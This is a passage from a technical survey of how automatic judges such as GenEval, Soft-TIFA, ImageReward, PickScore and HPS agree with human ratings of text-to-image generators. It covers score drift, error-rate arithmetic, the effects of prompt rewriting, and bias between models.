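| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 95.3 | 79.6 | 15.7 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 | 95.1 | 86.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 96.7 | 82.1 | 14.6 |

For the oldest two generators, GenEval's scores were within about three points of people's. For Gemini, its score was 75.4, which was 17.7 points too low. A developer who saw only that score would think that about a quarter of Gemini's images were wrong, when people rejected about 7%.

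GenEval also ranked Gemini, which people ranked first, below Qwen-Image and Bagel. People's acceptance rates for Gemini and Qwen-Image differed by only 0.7 percentage points, or about four images, so this reversal means little. The reversal with Bagel is more serious, because people accepted 5.4 points more of Gemini's images than of Bagel's, while GenEval accepted 3.4 points fewer.

With rewritten prompts, people accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from each of the last four generators, so GenEval's prompts are saturated. The difference between the best and the worst of the four is about ten images out of 553, which could easily be chance. GenEval's own scores for the same images run from 79.6 to 87.2, which makes the differences between the generators and the room for improvement look larger than people's judgments suggest.

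The raters' instructions explain some of the disagreement about positions. Raters could accept an object as "above" another if it was higher either in the scene or in the flat picture. One example in the instructions shows a couch and a cup from overhead and recommends answering that the couch is below the cup. GenEval compares only the boxes in the flat picture, so it can mark such an image wrong even if the detector makes no mistake.

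### Would the gap have widened anyway?

Kamath and colleagues attribute the widening gap to drift, in which GenEval's scores match human judgments less well as generators' images become less like those its detector was trained on. But much of the gap would appear even if GenEval's error rates had never changed.

The formula for a judge's reported score, pT + (1 − p)F, shows why. Suppose GenEval passes 85% of correct images (T) and 15% of wrong ones (F) from every generator, which is close to its original 83% agreement with people. In percentage points, the formula becomes:

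predicted score = 15 + 0.7 × human score

Kamath and colleagues did not make this calculation, but their human scores supply the numbers for it:

| Generator | People | Predicted | GenEval | GenEval minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 0.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 54.6 | 53.5 | −1.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2 | 67.6 | 69.8 | +2.2 |
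| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 68.9 | 69.6 | +0.7 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 66.2 | 62.9 | −3.3 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 76.4 | 78.8 | +2.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 79.7 | 81.4 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 80.2 | 75.4 | −4.8 |

If GenEval's error rates were the same for every model, the gap would still grow from −2.3 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 12.9 for Gemini, because Gemini produces fewer wrong images that GenEval could pass by mistake. Gemini's actual gap is 17.7 points, which leaves 4.8 points unexplained.

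The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because fitting a straight line to the eight pairs of scores gives almost exactly the same rates, 0.85 and 0.15. Constant rates are therefore compatible with the audit, but the table can't prove that the rates were constant.

The original study also raises doubts about how much the gap has grown. In 2023, people's score for IF-XL was already 11 points higher than GenEval's, nearly as large as the average gap of 12 points for the last four generators in the audit. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, people's score was 7 points above GenEval's in the original study and 2 points below it in the audit. The 2023 figures are less precise because raters saw images for only 100 prompts per generator, and the two groups of raters may have had different standards. Even so, the results don't show a simple change from good alignment in 2023 to poor alignment in 2025.

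*EPIC* (2026) describes a system that redraws and edits an image until it passes a set of automatic checks. GenEval rejected 227 of the system's images, and GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them, or 84%, did match their prompts. This isn't proof of drift, because most of a judge's rejections can be mistakes when nearly all the images are correct. If 95% of a generator's images are correct, a judge with T = 0.85 and F = 0.15 wrongly rejects 14.25% of all images and rightly rejects 4.25%, so 77% of its rejections are mistakes. GPT-5.5 is also an automatic judge, and it looked only at rejected images, so the check can't detect false passes.

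### Where constant error rates break down

The calculation treats GenEval as one judge with one pair of error rates, but its score is an average over six categories with different rates. Better generators get more of the hard prompts right, so hard prompts account for a larger share of their correct images. Suppose GenEval passes 95% of correct single-object images and 75% of correct images with two coloured objects. Given equal numbers of both prompts, a weak generator gets 90% of the first kind right and 10% of the second, so GenEval passes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 93% of its correct images. A strong generator does equally well on both kinds, and GenEval passes only 85% of its correct images. T falls by eight points although the judge is no worse at either task. A drop in overall agreement is therefore not enough to show drift, which would require comparing T and F between generators within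 each category.

Constant rates also can't explain the highest scores. If T were always 0.85, no generator could score above 85, but *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists scores of 95 and 97 for generators trained on GenEval's own verdicts. In *EPIC*, one generator went from 85.0 to 96.4 without further training when a VLM picked the best of 32 images. GenEval must therefore pass nearly all the correct images in such sets, probably because both training and selection favour images whose objects are easy for a machine to recognise.

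### Rewritten prompts

Many recent generators work better with long, detailed prompts, so developers often have a language model expand a short prompt first. The judge still compares the image with the original prompt. Kamath and colleagues used rewritten prompts that Bagel's developers had published, nearly all of them under 110 words. For "a photo of two backpacks", the rewritten prompt describes a black and a navy blue backpack side by side on a wooden floor, with details of the straps, zips and lighting.

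Rewriting the prompts helped every generator in the audit. The human score, which is the share of images people accepted, rose by 22.2 points for Flux.1-dev, by 15.8 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and by 2.4 for Qwen-Image, which had little room to improve. More images did match the original prompt, but the gains come from the rewriter and the generator together. Flux's score was 19.3 points below Qwen-Image's with the original prompts and slightly above it with the rewritten ones.

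Part of the rise in GenEval scores seems to have another cause. If error rates had stayed constant, Qwen-Image's gain of 2.4 points, as judged by people, should have raised its GenEval score by 1.7 points, but the score rose by 5.8. Gemini's gain of 3.6 points should have raised its score by 2.5, but the score rose by 6.7. All six generators' scores rose more than predicted, and the excess averaged 2.6 points.

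The wording of the rewritten prompts suggests why. The prompt for a green bus and a purple microwave specifies a photographic style, with both objects "positioned without overlap" and their colours clearly visible. These are close to the conditions under which GenEval's detector works best. Rewriting probably makes images easier to check as well as more often correct, and a few points of the reported gain come from producing images that suit the detector, whether or not anyone intended this.

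A rewriter that suits one generator may not suit another. *SCOPE* (2026) reports that with the Z-Image generator's rewriter, Qwen-Image scored 0.76 on GenEval, but Stable Diffusion 3 scored only 0.42 and Flux.1-dev only 0.44. All three scores are below what the audit found for these generators without rewriting, although the two papers may have used different settings. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) reports a smaller benefit of about 2% from a rewriter that learns from the images its prompts produce.

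Rewriting prompts can also be part of a search for good images. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) uses 24 versions of each GenEval prompt, all written to keep the original requirements. The resulting score is hard to compare with one from a single image generated from the original prompt.

### Bias against particular generators

The constant-rate calculation leaves mainly the low scores of Gemini and Flux unexplained. With 553 images, chance would typically move a generator's score about 1.5 points from its prediction. Gemini's shortfall of 4.8 points is about three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Flux's shortfall of 3.3 points could more easily be due to chance. However, the same two generators also scored lowest relative to the prediction with rewritten prompts, which makes chance a less likely explanation for either.

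The age of the generators doesn't explain the pattern, since Bagel and Qwen-Image are newer than Flux and both scored slightly higher than predicted. Gemini and Flux may produce images that look less like COCO photographs. The table and toothbrush examples make this plausible, but both came from Bagel, and the audit didn't measure how closely each generator's images resemble COCO.

Another possibility is that some developers have, deliberately or not, adapted their generators to GenEval. Kamath and colleagues name several papers that use it as a main test, including those on Stable Diffusion 3, Bagel and Qwen-Image. These three generators all scored above the prediction. They do not name Flux or Gemini as examples. With so few generators, the pattern could well be a coincidence.

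Whatever the cause, a correction that uses the same error rates for every model can't repair the ranking. Inverting the formula, as Lee and colleagues recommend for text judges, changes GenEval's scores to 94.9 for Qwen-Image, 91.1 for Bagel and 86.3 for Gemini. The first two are within four points of the human scores, but Gemini is still last of the three and almost seven points too low. Correcting Gemini's score would require its own error rates, which can only be measured with human labels for its images.

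Such differences between models also occur with text judges. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, one judge's T − F was 0.53 for one model's answers to biology questions and 0.18 for another's. Replacing GenEval's detector doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhatnagar used GenEval's rules with a newer detector that can look for any named object. According to human labels, this judge still rejected more correct images from one version of a generator than from another.

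Newer detectors can still make good judges. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompts that specify what an image should not contain, also uses a detector. To test the detector, three people labelled each of 600 images. The VLM judges that agreed with people about as well as the detector did had 8 to 38 billion parameters and needed 2.7 to 11.6 times as much memory. Kamath and colleagues used a VLM instead of a detector in their successor to GenEval.

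## GenEval 2: whether newer judges keep up with newer generators

Kamath and colleagues published GenEval 2 in December 2025, along with their audit of the original GenEval. The new benchmark has harder prompts, and its judge, Soft-TIFA, uses a VLM instead of an object detector. Kamath and colleagues also tested whether VLM judges agree less with people as generators change.

### The prompts

A program builds the 800 prompts from templates. A typical one is "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The vocabulary has 40 objects, half of them from COCO, and 18 colours, materials and patterns. It also has the numbers two to seven, six positions, and three verbs ("chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over"). Verbs only connect animals, but positions can also connect inanimate objects.

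The bicycle prompt has seven atoms. GenEval 2 has 100 prompts for each number of atoms from 3 to 10, while the original GenEval's prompts have at most four atoms.

### Nearly every atom, a third of the prompts

For half of the prompts, raters checked each atom of each generator's image, which gave 400 labelled images per generator. Only one rater labelled each image, but in a pilot, three raters agreed completely on 91% of 200 images.

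GenEval 2 was far from saturated in 2025. The best generator, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of the atoms right but only 35.8% of the whole prompts, since one wrong atom makes the image wrong. With the original prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image led with 84.4% of atoms and 31.0% of prompts.

Most of the difference between the two percentages arises because a prompt succeeds only if every atom is right. If Gemini had an independent 84.4% chance of getting each atom right, it would succeed on 60% of three-atom prompts, 18% of ten-atom prompts, and 36% of prompts overall. It actually succeeded on 58% of the shortest prompts but only 4% of the longest. It did worse on long prompts than the calculation predicts, probably because they contain more numbers and relations. Gemini got 99% of objects and 91% of attributes right, but only 70% of numbers and positions.

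### How Soft-TIFA works

TIFA uses a language model to write its questions, which can miss part of the prompt. Soft-TIFA takes its questions from the templates that produced the prompts, so it has one for every atom. The bicycle prompt has seven questions, including "How many bicycles are in the image?" and "Are the bicycles white?" Kamath and colleagues also include a question for "a", which doesn't count as an atom, in case the image has more than one of the object.

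The VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers each question from the image. Soft-TIFA records the probability P that the VLM gives to the expected answer, such as "four" or "yes", and combines the N probabilities in two ways:

arithmetic mean (AM) = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / N

geometric mean (GM) = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(1/N)

The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean is used to estimate whether the image matches the whole prompt, because one very low probability lowers it sharply.

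Take the five-atom prompt "four rabbits behind three bicycles", and suppose the VLM gives a probability of 0.99 to every expected answer except the one about "behind":

| Probability for "behind" | AM | GM | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (clearly right) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 (doubtful) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 (clearly wrong) | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

The product is included here, although Soft-TIFA doesn't use it, because it would be the chance that all five atoms are right if the probabilities were accurate and independent. With one doubtful atom, that chance is about one half, but the geometric mean is still 0.86, hardly lower than the arithmetic mean. With one clearly wrong atom, the geometric mean is still 0.39, and the same mistake in a ten-atom prompt would give 0.63.

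The geometric mean gets close to zero only if the VLM is extremely sure that the image contains a mistake. Kamath and colleagues show an image that Flux.1-dev generated for the bicycle prompt, for which the VLM gave each of the two expected numbers a probability below one in ten million. The arithmetic mean was 0.71 and the geometric mean was 0.01.

### Agreement on single images

Across images from original and rewritten prompts, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean predicted people's verdicts on whole prompts with an AUROC of 94.5%, compared with 93.0% for its arithmetic mean, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. All four used Qwen3-VL. On images from the original prompts alone, the geometric mean led VQAScore by only 0.7 points.

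GenEval 2 suits Soft-TIFA unusually well, because raters checked the same atoms that Soft-TIFA's questions cover and the templates guarantee that no atom is missing. Ordinary prompts are harder to split into atoms. When *EPIC* had a VLM break prompts into checkable requirements, another model judged the list complete for 97.6% of GenEval 2's prompts but only 73.5% of DrawBench's.

Soft-TIFA handles negation poorly. This doesn't affect its scores on GenEval 2, because none of the prompts ask for anything to be left out of the image, but it is a good reason not to use Soft-TIFA unchanged elsewhere.

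### Scores that are too high, and verbs that fail

The table compares Soft-TIFA's scores with people's for the original prompts, in percent:

| Generator | Atoms: people | Atoms: AM | Prompts: people | Prompts: GM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7 | 40.8 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45.3 | 50.1 | 4.3 | 9.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 64.5 | 66.3 | 14.0 | 21.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8 | 69.7 | 14.3 | 22.8 |
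| Flux.1-dev | 67.0 | 67.1 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Bagel | 71.7 | 70.9 | 16.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 80.8 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 82.8 | 31.0 | 44.6 |

The arithmetic mean is within two points of people's scores for the six newest generators. The same error rates across all generators explain its larger errors on the oldest two. If Qwen3-VL gave an average probability of 0.96 to atoms that people accepted and 0.13 to those they rejected, the predicted scores would be within two points of the real ones for all eight generators.

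The geometric mean is too high for every generator, especially Gemini (by 13.6 points). This may be because an image with a single wrong atom can keep much of its score, as in the worked example. The original GenEval scored Gemini 17.7 points too low, so a developer who switched benchmarks would replace a large underestimate with a large overestimate. The ranking is mostly right, although Flux drops from fourth to sixth among generators that people rated almost equally.

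The results show no sign that Qwen3-VL is biased towards Qwen-Image, although both come from the same company. The judge overestimates Qwen-Image's geometric mean by 7.0 points, about as much as it overestimates Bagel's and much less than it overestimates Gemini's.

Soft-TIFA is much too strict on verbs. Across Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini, people accepted 65.0% of the verb atoms, while Soft-TIFA's average score was 31.4%. This has little effect on the overall score because only 82 of the 800 prompts contain a verb (Park and Han, 2026, *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*). But a developer who relied on the separate verb score would try to fix the generator when the low score is partly due to the judge's errors.

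Another limitation is that Soft-TIFA checks only what the prompt mentions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, trained generators using a VLM that rewrote the prompts of failed images. In one test, they told this VLM to add warm sunset light to every scene. With one training method, more than 80% of Qwen-Image-2512's images then had an unrequested sunset, yet the geometric mean rose from 31.8 to 37.6.

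### Generators in 2026

Newer open generators have not exceeded the best scores from 2025. Qwen-Image-2512, a later version of Qwen-Image, had a geometric mean of 31.8 in Li and colleagues' tests, and FLUX.2-Klein-9B had 34.2 in *EPIC*. There are stronger generators in 2026, however. On another benchmark reported in *LLaDA-Image* (2026), Google's Nano-Banana 2.0 scored 59.8 and Qwen-Image-2512 scored 52.1.

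Soft-TIFA's results are fairly repeatable when the backbone stays the same. Park and Han measured 23.3 for Bagel with its reasoning turned on, close to the 23.1 in the original paper. In *EPIC*, five runs of one generator on 240 prompts had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which would be about one point on all 800 prompts.

Changing the judge's backbone affects the scores far more. Li and colleagues scored images for 400 of the prompts with Qwen3-VL-8B and with a second judge based on InternVL3.5-38B. Qwen-Image-2512 scored 33.9 with the first and 50.4 with the second. Both judges ranked the three generators in the same order, but a score of 50 is hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it.

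Searching for a good image produces much higher scores. *EPIC*'s redraw-and-edit system, which makes up to 32 calls to an image model, raised FLUX.2-Klein-9B's score from 34.2 to 71.5. In a blinded comparison on DrawBench, people found no significant difference between the system's images and single-attempt images in how well they matched the prompts. This suggests that much of the gain may not carry over, though it doesn't refute the gain on GenEval 2, because DrawBench has different prompts.

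Researchers also train generators on prompts like GenEval 2's. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) uses 50,000 training prompts made for GenEval 2 and keeps the official 800 for testing. This prevents a generator from learning the test prompts, but it can still learn the benchmark's style because the prompts use only 40 objects and a few templates.

### Do VLM judges go out of date?

A judge's average score can move away from people's even if its error rates stay the same, as in the constant-rate calculation for GenEval. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the share of correct images. For a pass/fail judge, it equals (1 + T − F) / 2. With T = 0.85 and F = 0.15, that is 0.85 whether people accept 42% of a generator's images or 93%. A fall in AUROC is therefore better evidence that the judge has become worse at telling a generator's correct images from its wrong ones.

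Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore and Soft-TIFA's geometric mean on three VLMs of different ages and calculated the AUROC for each of the eight generators. They report that VQAScore matched human judgments well on generators older than its backbone but less and less well on newer ones, while Soft-TIFA declined less. They tentatively suggest that when an image looks unfamiliar, a question about a single atom is easier to answer than one about the whole prompt, and they acknowledge that Soft-TIFA may still drift over a longer period.

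They plot the results for each generator and list the AUROC for all generators together, in percent:

| Backbone | Released | VQAScore: original prompts | VQAScore: rewritten | Soft-TIFA: original prompts | Soft-TIFA: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 93.1 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 92.9 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 93.5 | 90.5 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
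| GPT-4o | – | 92.1 | 89.6 | 91.7 | 88.8 |

Replacing Qwen2-VL with Qwen3-VL raises VQAScore's AUROC by 4.4 points on the original prompts but Soft-TIFA's by only 1.1, so Soft-TIFA depends less on a recent Qwen model. It has no such advantage with GPT-4o, where its AUROC is lower than VQAScore's and falls slightly more on images from rewritten prompts.

The experiment provides little evidence about timing. Qwen3-VL is newer than all eight generators, so the experiment can't show how well it judges later ones. Only Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large clearly came out between Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, which makes it hard to tell whether the two declines start at different times. Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini came out after both older backbones and before Qwen3-VL, so the experiment mostly tests whether Qwen3-VL has a larger advantage on these three generators than on the rest. It could have a larger advantage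 because its training data included similar images, but also because it is a better model in general.

### Other reasons for a falling AUROC

Newer generators also differ from older ones in ways that would make any judge's task harder. The next table is calculated from Kamath and colleagues' human labels for the original prompts. Its last column gives the AUROC of an imaginary judge that ignores the image and gives shorter prompts higher scores.

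| Generator | Correct images out of 400 | Wrong atoms per wrong image | AUROC from prompt length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 4.4 | 0.90 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 17 | 3.7 | 0.91 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 56 | 2.7 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57 | 2.4 | 0.83 |
| Flux.1-dev | 61 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Bagel | 64 | 2.2 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-Image | 107 | 1.6 | 0.77 |
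| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 124 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The imaginary judge can't drift, but its AUROC still falls from 0.90 with Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 0.75 with Gemini. All ten of Stable Diffusion 2.1's correct images are for prompts with three or four atoms, so prompt length predicts correctness well. Gemini also gets some long prompts right, so length is less predictive. A real judge's AUROC would fall less, because it also uses the image. But any judge whose scores tend to fall as prompts get longer benefits from the link between length and correctness, and that benefit shrinks with newer generators.

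Newer generators also make subtler errors. A wrong image from Stable Diffusion 2.1 has more than four wrong atoms on average, while one from Gemini has about one and a half. A judge that uses one question for the whole prompt may easily miss a single wrong number among seven correct details. Soft-TIFA uses a separate question to check that number, so it should be less affected. Subtler errors would therefore produce the larger decline for VQAScore that Kamath and colleagues found, even if the new images were not at all unfamiliar to the VLM.

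Chance also affects the results, at least for the oldest generators. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has only 10 correct images, so the AUROC for its images has a standard error of about five points, as large as many of the differences being compared.

If Qwen2-VL falls further behind Qwen3-VL on the newest generators, something about the backbone must be responsible. Both judge the same images, so prompt length and subtler errors can't explain the difference. Qwen3-VL may be more familiar with recent images or better at detecting small mistakes. Newer backbones aren't always better, though, as Ramos and colleagues found with Qwen3.8-27B.

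A better test would use the labels for each atom to compare the backbones only on images with equally long prompts and the same number of wrong atoms. If Qwen2-VL still did worse on Gemini's images than on Stable Diffusion 3's, and Qwen3-VL didn't, unfamiliar images would be the more likely cause.

So far, the evidence for using a recent backbone is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why it helps. Qwen3-VL is now used to score generators released after it, such as Qwen-Image-2512. Li and colleagues' training raised this generator's score by 11.4 points with Qwen3-VL as the judge and by 8.8 points with a second judge, confirming the improvement. But both judges use VLMs from 2025, and checking whether they have drifted from human judgment would require new human labels.

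## ImageReward, PickScore and HPS: scorers trained on human choices

ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS series are the best-known learned scorers. To make a learned scorer, researchers show people two images for the same prompt, record which one they choose, and train a network to predict the choice. Most of the judges described so far instead use a model trained for other work, such as matching captions to photographs or answering questions.

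### From a choice to a score

The network gives each image a score s. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person chooses image A over image B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. For every pair in the training data, the loss is

loss = −log P(chosen image),

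and training adjusts the network to make the average loss as small as possible. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, used this loss for their scorer.

Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle by a lake", and the network scores image A at 1.2 and image B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so P(A) = 0.69. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.37, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the scores the other way more than twice as hard. The strength of the push equals the probability the network gave to the rejected image, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

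PickScore uses the same formula but is also trained on ties. If the person has no preference, the target probability is 0.5 for each image, which pulls the two scores together.

HPSv3 replaces each score with an average and a standard deviation to represent uncertainty. If both scores in the example had a standard deviation of 1, P(A) would fall from 0.69 to about 0.64. This change raised accuracy on HPSv3's own test pairs only slightly, from 76.3% to 76.9% (Ma, Shui and colleagues, *HPSv3*, 2025).

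The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to the scores of both bicycle images wouldn't change it. Because training never compares images for different prompts, a bicycle image that scores higher than a castle image isn't necessarily the better picture.

### Whose choices, and whose images

The four scorers learned from different people and different generators:

| Scorer | Who chose | Sources of the images | Training pairs | Backbone |
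|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | Hired annotators | Stable Diffusion | About 137,000, including test pairs | BLIP |
| PickScore (2023) | 4,375 users of a web app | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL variants, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 583,747 | CLIP |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 57 contractors, including checkers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL-E 2, CogView2, COCO photographs | 645,090 | CLIP |
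| HPSv3 (2025) | Screened annotators and Midjourney users | 16 generators, including Flux.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, and photographs | 1.17 million | Qwen2-VL-7B |

Xu and colleagues took the prompts and images for ImageReward from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion users' prompts and the resulting images. For each prompt, annotators rated four to nine images for prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them from best to worst. The network, which was built on BLIP, was trained on pairs of images from these rankings, and a ranking of four images gives six pairs. It soon began to overfit the pairs, so the researchers kept 70% of BLIP's layers fixed during training.

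In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app to collect the training data for PickScore. Users typed their own prompts, saw two images, and chose one or called it a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. Users knew what they wanted from their prompts, whereas a hired annotator has to guess. But Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that 4.7% of the prompts in the Pick-a-Pic data account for 34.9% of the examples. Kirstain and colleagues gave frequent prompts less weight in training to limit the effect.

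Wu and colleagues also worried that DiffusionDB's prompts were unfair to generators that had not seen some of their words in training. About 15% of the prompts name the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% include the word "artstation". The team therefore had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences before generating the images for HPSv2.

Ma and colleagues added newer generators and high-quality photographs to HPSv2's data. Annotators first had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues used only the pairs with strong agreement for training. The Midjourney data came with choices that Midjourney users had made among four images.

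### Scorers built on newer VLMs

UnifiedReward, from 2025, is Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further on human preferences. It grades images, videos and written answers about images. A later version writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes three training stages: learning the format from examples, further training on selected answers, and reinforcement learning.

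DynEval-4B is a version of Qwen3-VL-4B trained to break a prompt into parts and score them, so it combines a learned scorer with a part-by-part judge. Ramos and colleagues group it with judges that learn from human ratings or a larger model's answers, so it doesn't depend only on choices between two images.

### What the number mixes

A person choosing between two images may care about how well they match the prompt, the lighting, a deformed hand, or all of these. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that scores like theirs mix prompt matching, fidelity and attractiveness. Wu and colleagues told annotators to consider prompt matching and image quality, and to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal".

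LAION's aesthetic predictor, an older model, helps show how much attractiveness affects people's choices. It scores how good an image looks without using the prompt, so it can't measure matching. Yet it predicted people's choices on HPSv2's test pairs 76.8% of the time, compared with 74.0% for ImageReward and 65.1% for plain CLIP. When Ma and colleagues ranked eleven generators, its ranking correlated with people's almost as well as ImageReward's did (0.76 and 0.77).

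The predictor did no better than chance on the web-app users' choices. This may be partly because the two images in an HPSv2 pair always come from different sources, so one often looks much better than the other, while the app also paired images from the same generator. A scorer can therefore do well on some preference data largely by recognising which generator makes nicer pictures.

The choices also depend on who makes them. In Xu and colleagues' data, two annotators agreed on only 65.3% of pairs, and ImageReward agreed with an annotator equally often. People agree far more when one image is clearly worse. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 93.1% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but on 65.2% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Such differences make accuracies from different test sets hard to compare.

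*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) deals with differences in taste by learning the preferences of each of 631 users of the web app separately. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the scorer a written criterion along with the prompt and images, so the same pair of images can get one verdict for following the prompt and another for colour. Most of its training pairs still record only a general preference.

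### How well they judge matching

The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings of matching. Ramos and colleagues took all but the VQAScore results from earlier papers.

| Judge | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.057 |
| ImageReward | 0.340 | 0.621 | 0.275 |
| PickScore | 0.354 | 0.428 | 0.392 |
| DynEval-4B | 0.595 | 0.802 | 0.546 |
| VQAScore with DynEval's backbone | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |

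PickScore and ImageReward do much better than CLIPScore, so learning from human choices teaches a network something about matching. Both do much worse than DynEval, but preference data doesn't explain much of DynEval's lead, since VQAScore uses the same backbone with no extra training and does slightly better than DynEval on two of the three tests.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to PickScore and ImageReward, because the correlations pool images for many prompts. These two scorers were trained only to compare images for the same prompt, so they may order such images better than a correlation of 0.35 suggests. Pooling can't fully explain the low correlations, though, because LPG-Bench compares images for the same prompt, and PickScore, HPS and ImageReward did about as well as guessing there on prompts of 250 words.

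ImageReward's correlation is 0.28 lower on GenAI-Bench than on TIFA160, probably in large part because GenAI-Bench's prompts are harder. Bias towards older images could also contribute, since TIFA160's images come from generators of 2023 or earlier, but DynEval's correlation also drops by 0.21 even though its backbone is from 2025.

Preference and prompt matching can also rank generators differently. HPSv3 gives Stable Diffusion XL an average score of 8.20 and Stable Diffusion 3 only 5.31. In Kamath and colleagues' audit of GenEval, people accepted far more images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium than from Stable Diffusion XL as matching their prompts. The two evaluations used different prompts, and HPSv3 may be right about which pictures people like, since its ranking of eleven generators had a correlation of 0.94 with people's ranking. But a developer who used HPSv3 to choose the generator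 that follows prompts better would probably choose the wrong one.

### Accuracy on newer images

Learned scorers might be expected to go out of date, because their training data contains only the generators that existed at the time. Ma and colleagues tested several on four sets of human choices. HPD v2 and HPD v3 are the datasets behind HPSv2 and HPSv3, and only HPD v3 includes recent generators. The table gives the percentage of choices that each scorer predicted:

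| Scorer | ImageReward's pairs | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPD v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no extra training | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| CLIP, trained on HPSv3's data | 62.4 | 63.9 | 82.3 | 63.5 |

HPSv2 scores 18 points lower on HPD v3 than on HPD v2, PickScore scores 14 points lower, and HPSv3 scores 8.5 points lower. The older scorers may drop more because they weren't trained on images like those in HPD v3.

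The last row contradicts that explanation. For this experiment, Ma and colleagues trained CLIP on the same data as HPSv3, including the newer images. It scored only 63.5% on HPD v3, slightly below PickScore and HPSv2, which were not trained on such images. Its score on HPD v2 was 19 points higher and nearly matched that of HPSv2, so poor training is unlikely to explain the low score on HPD v3.

The backbone seems to matter more than the age of the training images. Accuracy on HPD v3 was 66.3% with the small Qwen2-VL-2B, about the same as PickScore's, and 76.9% with the 7B version. Comparing two good images may require a backbone that detects finer details. The prompts may also matter, because VLMs wrote some of them as descriptions of photographs, and CLIP handles long prompts poorly.

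HPSv2's own test on unfamiliar images is less informative. Five of the nine generators in its test set were missing from its training data, but most of those five were weaker than the generators in that data. Its 83.3% accuracy is also slightly inflated because Wu and colleagues chose the training settings by accuracy on the same test set.

### Multimodal RewardBench 2

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) is a harder test, with generators and raters that none of these scorers learned from. It collected 1,000 pairs of images from generators such as GPT-image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Three professional annotators compared each pair, and the benchmark excludes pairs on which they disagreed strongly or had no clear preference. On the remaining pairs, individual annotators agreed 95.3% of the time.

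| Judge | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.0 |
| ImageReward | 54.0 |
| HPSv2 | 54.7 |
| PickScore | 58.6 |
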